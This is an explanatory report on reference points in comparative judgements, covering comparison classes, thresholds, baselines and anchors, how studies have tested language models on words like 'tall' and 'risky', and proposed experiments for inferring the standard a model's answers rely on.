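# Reference points in language models' comparative judgements

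## What "more", "large" and "risky" are measured against

A relative judgement places a thing on a scale by comparing it with something else, called the *reference point*. In "taller than her brother", the reference point is the brother's height. Plain "tall" is also relative, because it compares a person with some idea of how tall people usually are. Linguists, psychologists and economists have spent decades studying how people choose reference points. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now routinely make relative judgements about medicines, job offers and ways of getting to work, often without stating the reference point.

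Suppose a user asks an assistant whether cycling to work is risky and gets the answer "somewhat risky", while another user asks the same question and gets "riskier than driving". The first answer doesn't specify what cycling is compared with, which could be other ways of commuting, sports, or everything an ordinary adult does in a week. The second answer names driving but doesn't specify the cyclist, the road or the unit of measurement. A fit thirty-year-old on a separate cycle lane and a seventy-year-old on a trunk road do not run the same risk. If cycling is riskier per mile, the gap narrows and can even reverse when risk is counted per hour, because a cyclist covers fewer miles in an hour than a driver does. Counting per trip gives another result, because people tend to cycle for short trips.

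### The forms a relative judgement takes

"Riskier than driving" names its comparator. English marks the standard of comparison with "than", as the linguist Christopher Kennedy points out in *Modes of Comparison*, and what follows "than" need not be an item of the same kind. One of his examples compares the depth of a crater with the height of a 50-storey building, and another compares the length of a flight to Jupiter with how long "we expected" it to take. An assistant that writes "riskier than most people think" has also named a comparator, an expectation, but it hasn't told the user how large the risk is.

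Without a "than" phrase, a comparative such as "this is riskier" leaves the reader to find the second term. Mandarin speakers can leave that term unstated even without a comparative ending on the adjective. Kennedy (2004), in *Towards a Grammar of Vagueness*, gives the example *Zhangsan gao*, "Zhangsan tall". The sentence is ungrammatical on its own, but in the right conversation it means that Zhangsan is taller than someone the speakers already have in mind.

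A plain adjective such as "risky" has no grammatical slot for a comparator, but whether it applies still depends on the conversation. Kennedy observes that "The coffee in Rome is expensive" can count as true when people are discussing the cost of living in Italian cities and as false when they are comparing Rome with Chicago. He also shows that "Compared to Lee, Kim is tall" entails that Kim is taller than Lee but not that Kim is tall. Similarly, "compared to driving, cycling is risky" could be true even if both activities were very safe. If an assistant says this and the user remembers only "cycling is risky", the user has picked up a claim the assistant did not make.

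A rating such as "Risk: 4 out of 10" is less absolute than it looks. It requires some idea of what a 1 and a 10 would be, and that idea may depend on what else is in the prompt. A model can rate one item per prompt (*isolated evaluation*) or several together in one prompt (*joint evaluation*). In joint evaluation, it could use the other items as standards.

The last form is an instruction or report of change, such as "slightly more" or "much less than before", which leaves out the starting level. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested how a model responds with and without that level. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, set the share of working time that architects spend on innovation. Tabach asked it for increases using ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically". When the prompt gave no current level, requests for a small increase ("slightly", "marginally", "somewhat"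 or "mildly" more) all produced a share of exactly 50%, in all 30 runs per word with randomness set to zero. When the prompt gave a current level of 0% or 5%, the stronger words produced shares about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. At a current level of 75%, all ten words had the same median result, 80%. The test covered one small model and one artificial task, but it shows how much the meaning of "slightly more" can depend on a number that users may not think to supply.

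### Comparison class, threshold, baseline and anchor

"Reference point" is the general term. Four narrower ones do different work, and people easily run them together.

A *comparison class* is the set of things that something is compared with when it is called large, risky or good. In one of Kennedy's examples, Spartacus is a pug. If pugs tend to outlive the average dog, Spartacus can be old for a dog but not yet old for a pug.

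A *threshold* is the degree on the scale above which the word applies. Syrett (2010), in *Meaning and Context in Gradable Adjectives*, describes it as something like an average or norm relative to the comparison class. The class alone does not determine the threshold. For example, if Spartacus is 5 and is compared with five other dogs aged 2, 3, 4, 6 and 15, their median age is 4 and their mean age is 6. He is old by a median cut-off, which Kennedy attributes to the linguist Klein, but not by the mean, which Kennedy himself uses as a first approximation. Under a third proposal, from Graff, his age must exceed the norm by an amount that is significant given the speakers' interests, so two people with the same five dogs in mind could still disagree.

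A *baseline* is a value, state or option from which someone measures a difference. A commuter who moves from a canal path to a main road can truthfully say that the ride has become riskier, with the canal path as the baseline. The main road may still not be *risky*, since both routes may fall below the threshold for that word. The canal path is a single option, whereas a comparison class would be a set of commutes.

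Psychologists who study choices between gambles usually use "reference point" to mean a baseline. In prospect theory, the best-known account of such choices, the baseline is the status quo. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) proposes a different baseline for choices between a gamble and a sure thing: the outcome the person gets by refusing the gamble. This changes what counts as a loss. For example, someone might choose between a sure $50 and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. She cannot lose on the toss if the baseline is the money she has now, but she loses $50 half the time if the baseline is the sure $50.

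An *anchor* is a number or item in view that pulls a judgement towards it, whether or not it is a sensible standard. In the classic demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in groups that saw a 10 and 45% in groups that saw a 65. The wheel's number was the standard of comparison in the first question, but it was irrelevant to the second, where it still shifted the median estimate by 20 points.

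Researchers have found similar biases in language models, though *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes earlier results as mixed across model families. Its anchoring experiment presents the same numbers either as the output of a random generator or as figures from a reliable source. A careful judge should move towards a figure from a reliable source, because it is evidence. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchoring even when they were accurate.

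An extreme item can shift ratings of other items towards it, which psychologists call *assimilation*, or away from it, which they call *contrast*. Brewer (2003) describes a model of human judgement in which contrast occurs when an extreme anchor stands out so clearly from a moderate target that it becomes the standard of comparison, as when cycling to work seems less risky next to BASE jumping. Graeber and Enke (2026), in *Comparisons*, propose that inputs to a decision produce contrast and outputs produce assimilation. For example, people work less when a colleague's hourly rate (an input) is higher, but more when typical daily earnings (an output) are higher. The rule fitted 101 of the 102 earlier papers they could classify, although they concede that the classification was partly subjective. If it also held for a language model, a high accident rate for motorcycling would lower the model's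 risk rating for cycling, while a high risk *rating* for motorcycling would raise it. This remains a prediction for models, because all of their evidence is from people.

The vocabulary varies between fields. Graeber and Enke group reference points, anchors, goals, expectations and peers together as "comparison points". A seminar abstract, *Anchors, Target Values, and Credit Card Payments*, criticises academics for often using "anchor" and "reference point" interchangeably, and reserves "reference point" for targets that people work to reach. This report uses the term more broadly, to include things nobody is aiming for, such as driving when cycling is compared with it. An *anchor model* is the one model against which evaluators compare all the others in a pairwise test, and the term is unrelated to the anchoring effect in psychology.

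### What a language model has to go on

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, using patterns it learned in training on a very large body of writing. For the cycling question, it can draw on that training and on the text in its context window. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. The window holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or search results, and the answer so far. Unless the user has mentioned a detail such as a bad knee or a fast road, the reference point has to come from training or from the wording of the question.

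Long conversations can fill a model's context window. Chat interfaces can drop the oldest messages first, and Anthropic offers developers a service that replaces the earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary. If a user began by asking the model to make every comparison with taking the bus, her request may be gone much later in the conversation, or survive only in paraphrase.

Separate calls to a model share no memory by default. OpenAI's *Conversation state* documentation calls each text generation request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation each time, apart from a trial feature that stores a thread for a short while. If one call rates the risk of cycling 4 out of 10 and a fresh call rates skiing 5, any common standard behind the two ratings came from training or from something the two prompts shared,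 because the second call had no access to the first rating. Researchers can also write the earlier assistant messages in a conversation themselves, for example by inserting an answer about motorcycling to test how it affects the next answer about cycling.

A model's answer also depends on chance, because the software usually picks each continuation at random from a range of options with different probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the less probable options more likely to be picked. The same prompt might therefore produce "somewhat risky" once and "fairly safe" the next time. For this reason, Tabach repeated every prompt 30 times at each of two temperatures, and found that the higher temperature spread the numbers out but did not restore the missing differences between the words.

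After initial training, developers train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, and this affects how polite it is and how readily it hedges. The "somewhat" in "somewhat risky" could therefore indicate a degree of risk or just be a habit of speech. Tabach had the same doubt about the 50% default, and left open whether it came from the frequency of 50% in the training text or from later training that rewards moderate replies.

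### Stated, conveyed and operative reference points

The *stated* reference point is the standard a model names, either in the comparison itself or when asked. In "riskier than driving", driving is the stated reference point.

The *conveyed* reference point is the standard that a reasonable reader would think the comparison relies on. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), a guide to mathematical models of how listeners interpret speakers, gives the example of a listener who hears that a person is "tall" and has to work out whether the speaker means tall for a young child or tall for a basketball player. The answer depends partly on *common ground*, which is what both parties take for granted and assume the other does too.

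The *operative* reference point is the standard whose change would change the model's judgement, other things being equal. Finding it takes an experiment, and Kahneman (1991) reports a set of examples done on people. The puzzle behind them is similar to the cycling question: is a friend's bet at the racetrack risky compared with other people's bets, or with her own earlier ones? Students saw past scores for three people in some activity and then rated a new score for each person on a seven-step scale from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". Some were told to compare the score with the person's own record, some were told to compare it with the group, and some had no instruction.

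In one case the same score averaged −1.86 against the person's own record and +1.73 against the group. Students without instructions averaged −0.96, with a variance about six times that of either instructed group. Hardly anyone held the view that the average suggests; most had apparently picked one standard and a minority the other. Over all the cases, Kahneman estimates that 81% of the uninstructed judgements used the person's own record. A second experiment changed only the warm-up task. Students now ranked all nine past scores together, where before they had picked out each person's middle score, and the 81% fell to 48%. The rating question was word for word the same. (A model sampled a hundred times could split in the same way, and its average rating would hide the split.)

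The third experiment has the best design to copy. The experimenters told students to judge each person by his or her own record, and varied the rest of the group so that the same person was the best of the three in one version and in the middle in the other. If the group had influenced the ratings despite the instructions, that person's ratings should have differed between versions. Only one of 18 comparisons reached statistical significance, about what chance would produce. As far as a sample of 50 can show, the students used the standard they were given.

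A language model's conveyed, stated and operative reference points can all differ, as an invented conversation shows. A user writes that she has always walked to work, that her brother goes by motorcycle, and that she is thinking of buying a bicycle. She asks whether cycling is risky, and the assistant answers "somewhat risky". She is deciding whether to give up walking, so a reasonable reader takes the answer to mean risky compared with walking, which is the conveyed reference point. When she asks what the assistant is comparing cycling with, it replies "driving a car", which is the stated reference point. A researcher then reruns her original question many times in fresh calls, changing one detail at a time. The answer stays the same when the researcher replaces her walk with a bus ride, or adds a sentence describing driving as much safer or much more dangerous than usual. But when the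 brother takes the train, "somewhat risky" becomes "risky". The operative reference point was therefore the motorcycle, which the assistant mentioned in neither its answer nor its explanation.

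## How the standard for a word such as "tall" is set

Linguists usually analyse "tall" as a measurement plus a threshold. The adjective maps a person to a degree, in this case a height, and the sentence compares that degree with the threshold. Other words in the sentence often supply the threshold. *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* gives three examples: "two meters long" sets it at two metres, "longer than this knife" at the length of the knife, and "too long to fit in the rack" at the greatest length that would still fit. "That pole is long" contains no such words. It is true if the pole's length exceeds some threshold θ, and the usual answer is that context sets θ.

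### Relative and absolute adjectives

The standard for some adjectives depends less on context than the standard for others. In *Vagueness and Grammar* (2007), Kennedy separates relative adjectives, such as "tall", from absolute ones, such as "full". If one rod is 20 cm long and another is 30 cm, a request for "the long one" works, even if neither is long for a rod. If one glass is a third full and another is half full, a request for "the full one" fails, because neither glass is full. The threshold for "full" is at the top of its scale, while the threshold for "wet" is at the bottom, since any moisture will do.

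The difference comes from the adjectives' scales. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally distinguish open scales from closed ones and argue that the type of scale affects which modifiers an adjective can take. Fullness has a maximum and height doesn't, so "completely full" sounds normal and "completely tall" sounds odd.

"Safe" looks absolute, since "completely safe" sounds natural, and taken strictly it means no risk at all. In practice it usually tolerates a little risk, as in "a safe car". "Risky" needs a threshold somewhere above zero in practice, because if any risk were enough, walking and staying in bed would be risky too and the word would be useless. People also say "risky for a commute", just as they say "tall for a jockey". This is so even though "slightly risky" is fine and "completely risky" is odd, a pattern shared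 with "wet" that would suggest any risk is enough. An assistant that calls cycling "not completely safe" tells the user almost nothing, because the same is true of every other way of getting to work.

"Better" is a comparative, so it needs a second item to compare against but no threshold. Its base form, "good", is relative, so a good time for a first marathon would be a bad one for an Olympic runner.

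### What a comparison class does in the grammar

Linguists agree that the comparison class matters, but they disagree about how it gets into the meaning of the sentence.

On Klein's view, an adjective such as "big" has a meaning only relative to a comparison class. It sorts the members of the class into those that are big, those that aren't and those in between, without using degrees of size. Kennedy's account does use degrees, and it gives the class a smaller role. In his account, "for a jockey" limits the adjective to jockeys, which is why "tall for a jockey" sounds wrong when said of a basketball player, but context still sets the threshold.

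The noun next to the adjective is a clue to the comparison class, but the speaker can override it. In a simpler theory, the noun is always the class, so an expensive BMW is a car that is expensive for a BMW. Kennedy gives a counterexample in which someone calls a car an expensive BMW but adds that it isn't expensive *for* a BMW, because it is the cheapest model the company makes.

Philosophers also dispute whether the speaker's intentions fix the standard. *Metasemantics without semantic intentions* argues that they don't. On its account, statistical reasoning produces the standard from a salient comparison class and the facts about that class. If this is right, a reader could judge an assistant's use of "risky" against a definite standard without first settling whether the assistant intended one.

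### Why "riskier" does not imply "risky"

A comparative makes no use of θ, so cycling can be riskier than driving without being risky.

Cong (2022), in *Pre-trained Language Models' Interpretation of Evaluativity Implicature*, tested whether two early language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the much smaller question-answering model Macaw, wrongly infer from "Maria is taller than Sophie" that Maria is tall. In the main version of the task, a detective reports a single sentence to a police chief, and the model generates an answer about what the chief can conclude. Cong tested 32 adjectives in three constructions ("tall", "as tall as" and "taller than") and measured how close each answer was in meaning to a sentence such as "Maria is tall". A high score after "taller than" would suggest that the model had made the wrong inference.

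The plain form scored highest for both models, in line with earlier judgements from 95 people. GPT-3's scores were lowest for comparatives and intermediate for "as tall as", while Macaw's results were less stable. Cong concedes that the similarity measure is crude. It can't reliably separate an answer that draws the inference from one that merely mentions Maria's height. A model that only repeated the detective's words would also score highest on the plain form, because those words are the target sentence. Asking "Is Maria tall?" and allowing "can't tell" as an answer would be a cleaner test and worth running on current models.

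### Inferring the threshold and the height together

Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed a model of how context sets the threshold θ. In their model, a listener who hears "tall" works out the threshold and the person's height at the same time, using what the speaker and listener both know about heights in the class. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) explains that, in this model, the taller Mary is, the more likely she is to be above the threshold, so learning that she is tall raises the listener's estimate of her height.

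The model has three steps. *Fixing free parameters*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the formulas. They are written here with *h* for height and *u* for what the speaker says, which is either "tall" or nothing. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The value is worked out for every option, and the values are then rescaled to add up to 1.

$$P_{L_0}(h \mid u, \theta) \propto P(h) \times [u \text{ is true of } h \text{, given } \theta]$$

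$$P_{S_1}(u \mid h, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,(\log P_{L_0}(h \mid u, \theta) - C(u))\big)$$

$$P_{L_1}(h, \theta \mid u) \propto P(h)\,P(\theta)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid h, \theta)$$

The first line describes a literal listener, L₀, who knows the threshold and rules out every height below it. The second describes a speaker, S₁, who knows the person's height and scores each option by how well it would lead L₀ to that height, minus a penalty C for the effort of speaking. The number α controls how strongly the speaker favours the option with the better score. The third describes the real listener, L₁, who knows neither the height nor the threshold. L₁ considers which combinations of the two would have made the speaker likely to say "tall", and weights them by how common each height is.

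In this invented example, gymnasts have five possible heights, from 150 to 170 cm in steps of 5, and basketball players have five, from 180 to 220 cm in steps of 10. In both classes, 10% of people have the lowest height, 20% the next, 40% the middle one, 20% the next and 10% the highest. Every height is equally likely in advance to be the threshold, and a person at or above the threshold counts as tall. As in the textbook, α is 2, and the cost is 1 for speaking and 0 for silence.

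Take a threshold of 165 cm and a gymnast who is exactly 165 cm tall. If the speaker says nothing, the literal listener gives the true height a probability of 0.2. If the speaker says "tall", only 165 and 170 cm survive, and the probability of the true height rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. "Tall" gets a weight of 0.67² × e⁻² ≈ 0.060 and silence gets 0.2² = 0.040, so the speaker says "tall" about 60% of the time. The result is the same for a gymnast of 170 cm. Repeating the calculation for every threshold gives this table:

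| Height: gymnast / basketball player | Share of class at this height | Share at or above it | Chance the speaker says "tall" if this is the threshold and the person reaches it | Listener's probability that this is the threshold | Listener's probability that this is the height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 / 180 cm | 10% | 100% | 12% | 18% | 2% |
| 155 / 190 cm | 20% | 90% | 14% | 19% | 8% |
| 160 / 200 cm | 40% | 70% | 22% | 23% | 28% |
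| 165 / 210 cm | 20% | 30% | 60% | 27% | 32% |
| 170 / 220 cm | 10% | 10% | 93% | 14% | 30% |

The listener initially expects a gymnast to be 160 cm tall and a basketball player to be 200 cm. Hearing "tall" raises the average estimate to about 164 cm for the gymnast and about 208 cm for the basketball player, even though the listener was not told what "tall" means for either class. The shift is twice as large for the basketball player because basketball players' heights are twice as spread out.

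The most probable threshold is the fourth height. A threshold at the bottom would make "tall" true of everybody, so a speaker would have little reason to say it. A threshold at the top would make the word very informative, but it would apply to only one person in ten. The documentation of Linglib, a code library for formal linguistics, calls this middle region the "pragmatic sweet spot".

The speaker step changes the listener's estimate. A listener who skipped it and merely kept every combination in which the person reaches the threshold would expect the tall gymnast to be 162 cm. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* mentions simulations by Goodman and Lassiter in which skipping the step made interpretations too weak, though it describes the question as open.

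To apply the model to real words, researchers need real distributions. *Fixing free parameters* uses people's ratings of how probable different prices are, which peak at around $175 for watches and $625 for laptops, so "expensive" suggests different prices for the two. For "risky", the listener would need an idea of how risk is distributed within a class such as commutes or sports, and most people probably have a poor idea of that.

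### When the listener has to guess the class

In the example, the listener knew that "tall" meant tall for a gymnast. In 2017 Michael Henry Tessler and co-workers extended the model to a listener who doesn't know this. Told that John is a basketball player and that he is tall, the listener considers two classes: basketball players and people in general. The last formula gains a term for the class *c*:

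$$P_{L_1}(h, \theta, c \mid u) \propto P(h \mid k)\,P(\theta)\,P(c)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid h, \theta, c)$$

Here *k* is what the listener already knows about John (that he is a basketball player), and *c* is the class the speaker may have had in mind.

A simplified calculation shows how world knowledge helps identify the comparison class for "tall". *Fixing free parameters* uses made-up distributions in which people in general have an average height of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Basketball players average 1, footballers 0 and gymnasts −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The calculation assumes that "tall" means at least one standard deviation above the class average, that speakers use the word whenever it is true, and that the general class and the athlete's own class are equally likely beforehand. Half of all basketball players are then tall for a person, but only 16% are tall for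 a basketball player, so "tall" is about three times as likely to mean tall for a person. Only 2% of footballers are tall for a person, while 16% are tall for a footballer, so "tall" is about seven times as likely to mean tall for a footballer. Almost no gymnast is tall for a person, so a "tall" gymnast is nearly certain to be tall for a gymnast, and may well be shorter than the average person.

Sentence structure also affects which standard people infer. In *Informational goals, sentence structure, and comparison class inference*, Tessler, Tsvilodub and colleagues observe that a noun can identify an object or set the standard for judging it. In "That Great Dane is big", the noun helps the listener find the right dog, so it needn't also set the standard, and the speaker may mean big for a dog. In "That's a big Great Dane", the word "that" has already picked out the dog, so the noun can set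 the standard. Three pre-registered experiments found that people do use the noun in this way. If language models do the same, "Is this e-bike risky?" and "Is this a risky e-bike?" could get different answers about the same e-bike, because the first would compare it with other ways of travelling and the second with other e-bikes.

### Thresholds in language models

Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, tested whether a language model could produce the thresholds without doing the Bayesian calculation explicitly. They used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI code-writing model that is now several generations old. The prompt contained a short program describing a tug-of-war game in which players' strength averages 50, with a standard deviation of 20. The model had to translate sentences such as "Jack is strong" into a line of code saying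 that Jack's strength exceeds some number. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each multiple of 10 from 0 to 100. In each of two experiments, they also asked about 30 people to set the threshold with a slider.

The first experiment did not specify a league. For "Jack is strong", the model put most of its probability above 50, and for "very strong" the probability shifted higher. The model's distributions resembled people's for every sentence about strength without negation, but for only half of those with it, such as "not weak". It did worse with "weak" and "not strong". For these it tended to set the threshold too high, and it matched people only on a control sentence, "Jack has at most average strength".

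The second experiment added three leagues with average strengths of 30 for beginners, 50 for intermediates and 70 for professionals. Sentences placed Jack in a league by name ("very strong for a beginner"), by a synonym ("a novice") or by allusion ("someone new to the game"). The model's thresholds resembled people's for 17 of the 18 sentences, and the exception was a sentence that used an allusion.

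This is a good result for a model of that age, with two reservations. First, "resembled" means that the model's distribution was closer to people's than scrambled versions of the same numbers were, which is not a demanding standard. Second, the prompt supplied the distributions and the sentences supplied the class, so the model had to find the right league and a sensible number but never had to infer what Jack was being compared with.

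In a larger test, *MASP* (Gao, Ding and Liu, 2025) put more than 80,000 questions in English and Chinese to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. A typical question states that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, then asks whether it follows that a 110 cm plant is "very tall" or "slightly tall". The last height varies in steps of 2 cm, so the answers show the height at which each phrase begins to apply.

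Stronger modifiers raised the threshold for both models and people, but the two differed on weaker ones. People's agreement with "slightly tall" and "relatively tall" peaked at a certain height, such as 110 cm, and fell for taller plants, whereas the models became more willing to accept these phrases as the plant got taller. In English, GPT-4o's answers correlated with people's at 0.87 for plain "tall" and 0.70 for "slightly tall". Claude Haiku 4.5 also had trouble with the weakest words in Tabach's test.

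Some of the gap between models and people may come from differences in the questions they were given. People filled in a range ("A slightly tall plant is between __ cm and __ cm"), which forced them to give an upper limit. The models were given one height at a time and had to judge whether the sentence followed from it. A person could reasonably think that a 140 cm plant is at least slightly tall and still write "105 to 115" in the blanks.

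The findings on negation are unclear. Gao and colleagues say in their abstract that most models fail to understand negated modifiers, but they conclude in the results section that the models could tell "not very tall" from "very not tall". They collected no human answers for these phrases and compared the models with a theoretical curve. They also found that models with higher scores on general benchmarks agreed more with people, so today's models may well do better than any of the 11 they tested.

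### Learned word use or inference about a class

The main objection to reading these results as evidence of class inference is that a model can set the threshold for "strong" where people do without inferring anything about a class. Its training text contains many sentences in which people call things strong, tall or risky. A model that reproduced those patterns would usually set "strong for a beginner" below "strong for a professional", even if it knew nothing about how strength is distributed in either group. Lipkin and colleagues raise this possibility and think their data at least partly support it.

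One argument against the threshold account of models is their trouble with negation. On that account, anyone who has a threshold for "strong" can also interpret "not strong", which covers everyone below the threshold. A model that had only learned typical uses of each phrase could handle one well and the other badly, as code-davinci-002 did. The argument is weaker for later models, since those in MASP treated plain "not tall" as the complement of "tall".

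For a familiar question such as whether cycling is risky, the two explanations predict much the same answer. They come apart when the same thing has to change its label because its surroundings have changed. Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, built a test of this kind for models that take an image and a sentence. Each image shows five to nine coloured shapes, and the model judges whether a sentence such as "The red circle is a big object" is true. The rule for "big", taken from an earlier study of how people use "tall", depends on the largest and smallest sizes in view:

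$$T = \text{Max} - k \times (\text{Max} - \text{Min})$$

The value of *k* averages 0.29 and varies a little from image to image, to imitate disagreement between speakers. If the sizes run from 30 to 100, the threshold is about 80 and a shape of size 80 is big. If the largest shape is 120 instead, the threshold rises to about 94 and the same shape is small, so a model that had memorised which sizes count as big would fail.

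The two better models were right about 93–94% of the time when the class was everything in view, where guessing would score 50%. When the class was only the shapes of one kind, as in "The white rectangle is a big rectangle", their accuracy fell to 88% and 78%. So these models had learned a threshold that changes with the class. But none of the models acquired a general notion of "big" that it could combine freely with other words, as four-year-olds can with "tall". The models were small and trained only for this task, so the result is weak evidence of what a large language model can do, though the design is still useful.

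A similar test for language models could use Lipkin and colleagues' tug-of-war game with the leagues swapped, so that beginners average 70 and professionals 30. If the model set a lower threshold for "strong for a professional" than for "strong for a beginner", it would be following the stated distributions rather than the words' usual associations. To test whether the model also infers the comparison class, the researcher could mention Jack's league in passing and then say only "Jack is strong". The model would have to decide whether that means strong for his league or for players in general.

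Passing would not show which rule the model used. The rule in Pezzelle and Fernández's test depends only on the largest and smallest members of the class, while the threshold for Lassiter and Goodman's listener depends on how many members lie above each point. A researcher can tell the two apart by changing the middle of the distribution. If the shares of gymnasts at the five heights were 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the Bayesian listener's most probable threshold would drop from 165 to 160 cm, while the range rule's threshold would stay at about 164 cm.

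## How to infer a reference point from a model's outputs

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant about a flat that costs $1,500 a month in the city of Arden, and the assistant answers, "This rent is high." The typical rent in Arden is $1,000, and the most expensive fifth of flats there start at $1,400. The typical rent nationwide is also $1,400.

The assistant could have compared the flat with others in Arden and called only the most expensive fifth of rents high. It could have used the same flats but a different rule, such as 40% above the typical rent. Or it could have compared the flat with the whole country and called anything above the typical rent high. Each explanation pairs a comparison class with a threshold, and all of them fit the answer, which rules out only thresholds above $1,500. The difference matters if the user next looks at a $1,900 flat in Belmont, where the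 typical rent is $2,000. That rent is high by the national standard but lower than most rents in Belmont.

People use background knowledge to solve this problem, as when they hear that a gymnast is tall. *Warm (for Winter)* (Tessler and Goodman, 2022) reports two main influences on which class listeners choose: how common the class is in ordinary usage, and a preference for everyday categories such as "dog" over "Great Dane" or "animal". A researcher studying a language model can't simply assume that it shares these preferences, because whether it does is part of what she wants to find out.

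### Varying the size of the item

The simplest experiment changes the rent and nothing else. The researcher asks "Is this rent high?" about flats in Arden at $800, $900 and so on up to $2,000. She makes many fresh calls at each price, so that no answer can use an earlier flat as its standard. She then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the share of "yes" answers:

$$P(\text{high} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(x - T)/s)}$$

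Here *x* is the rent, *T* is the rent at which the model answers "yes" half the time, and *s* measures how gradually the share of "yes" answers rises with the rent. If *s* is $200, that share reaches 75% when the rent is about $220 above *T*.

The method comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to perceived ones. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to drivers' judgements of which of two accelerations was higher. The point where the curve crosses 50% is called the point of subjective equality, because the driver can't tell the two accelerations apart there.

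Suppose the crossing for Arden is $1,400. The researcher now knows the threshold in dollars, but she still doesn't know the comparison class, because all three explanations predicted $1,400.

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) used this method on five models. It asked them whether a user should accept a payment for a 60-minute delay to an appointment, at 49 offers from $1 to $25, and used logistic regression to find the offer at which each model switched from rejecting to accepting. The paper recorded any switch point outside this range as $1 or $25, so an estimate of $25 could stand for a much larger sum. The estimates also depended on the wording of the prompt. With two versions, Mistral Large 3 had average switch points between $9 and $18, depending on the continent the user came from, but with a third version its switch point was $25 for every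 country in the world.

A fitted curve can also cross 50% when the model's actual share of "yes" answers never does. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models questions such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored each question from −3 to +3 for how much the tool would help, and "yes" was correct for any score above zero. In 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined crossings, the share of "yes" answers never reached 50% at any score. A plain step from a low to a high share predicted new answers as well as the curve did, and the researchers trusted only the sign and rank order of the crossings.

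One remedy is to let the curve level off below 100% or above 0%. *The Whole Warps the Parts* (2026) does this for people's judgements of which shape is larger:

$$P(\text{larger} \mid x) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + \exp(-k(x - \mu))}$$

*L* and *U* are the lowest and highest shares, μ is the rent at which the curve is halfway between them, and *k* is the slope. If a model calls even the largest rents high only 80% of the time, *U* is 0.8 and the midpoint of the curve is at 40%. With the same gradual change as before, the 50% crossing would be about $100 above the midpoint. The researcher has to say which of the two she calls the threshold.

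### Changing the class and comparing the candidates

To find the comparison class, the researcher has to keep the rent the same and change its context. She moves the flat to Belmont, where the typical rent is $2,000 and the most expensive fifth of flats start at $2,400. The three explanations now predict different crossings. If "high" means 40% above the city's typical rent, the crossing should move to $2,800. If it means the most expensive fifth, the crossing should move to $2,400. If the model uses the national rent, the crossing should stay at $1,400.

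She doesn't need to fit a whole new curve. Suppose she asks about a $2,600 flat in Belmont in 20 fresh calls, and the model calls the rent high in 13 of them. Assuming that *s* is $200, as in Arden, she can work out how probable this result is under each standard:

| Candidate standard | Crossing in Arden | Crossing in Belmont | Predicted chance of "high" for a $2,600 flat in Belmont | Likelihood of 13 out of 20, relative to the best candidate |
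|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive fifth in the city | $1,400 | $2,400 | 73% | 1 |
| 40% above the city's typical rent | $1,400 | $2,800 | 27% | about 1 in 400 |
| Above the national typical rent | $1,400 | $1,400 | 99.8% | about 1 in 3 trillion |

Here the researcher reasons like the Bayesian listener who hears "tall", with the language model as the speaker.

The ratio of 400 to 1 is sensitive to the assumed value of *s*. If the model's answers changed more gradually in Belmont, with an *s* of $400, the ratio would fall to about 20 to 1. All 20 calls also used the same wording and the same flat, so they provide little evidence about whether another wording would give the same result. More calls with that prompt would only measure the answer to it more precisely.

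The flat's rent also has to be near the threshold. A rent of $6,000 would be high by every standard in the table, so the model's answer would be the same wherever the flat was. A researcher who tested only that rent might conclude that the city makes no difference.

He and colleagues varied the class by changing only the user's country, using 193 countries. Averaged over the five models and three wordings, the crossing was $12.20 for European countries and $7.50 for African ones. This shows that the country affected the judgement, but not why. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a country's mean income accounted for more than 80% of the variation between countries. That is consistent with a standard based on local earnings, local prices or a vague impression of how rich a country is, since all of these tend to rise together. Varying the income that the user mentions while keeping the country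 the same could separate these explanations.

Names of real cities and countries carry many associations. A researcher can avoid these by inventing cities and listing their rents in the prompt, as with Arden and Belmont, but then the listed numbers might act as anchors. A control prompt could use the same numbers for something irrelevant, such as the listings' reference codes. If the crossing moved just as much, the model would not be treating the numbers as rents.

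### Swapping the two items

When a prompt contains two items, the researcher can swap their order or their roles. To swap the order, she lists the Arden flat first in half of the calls and second in the other half. To swap the roles, she asks whether the Arden flat is better value than the Belmont, and then whether the Belmont flat is better value than the Arden. If the model answers "yes" to both questions, its answers contradict each other.

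Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models choose between pairs of gambles, swapped the order of the options, and gave the same gambles to 360 people. Their consistency score is 1 minus the average change in the choice rate when the order is swapped. For example, a model that picks a gamble in 8 of 10 runs when it comes first and in 4 of 10 when it comes second scores 0.6 for that pair. Order made almost no difference to reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, but it strongly influenced conversational models. People were closer to the reasoning models.

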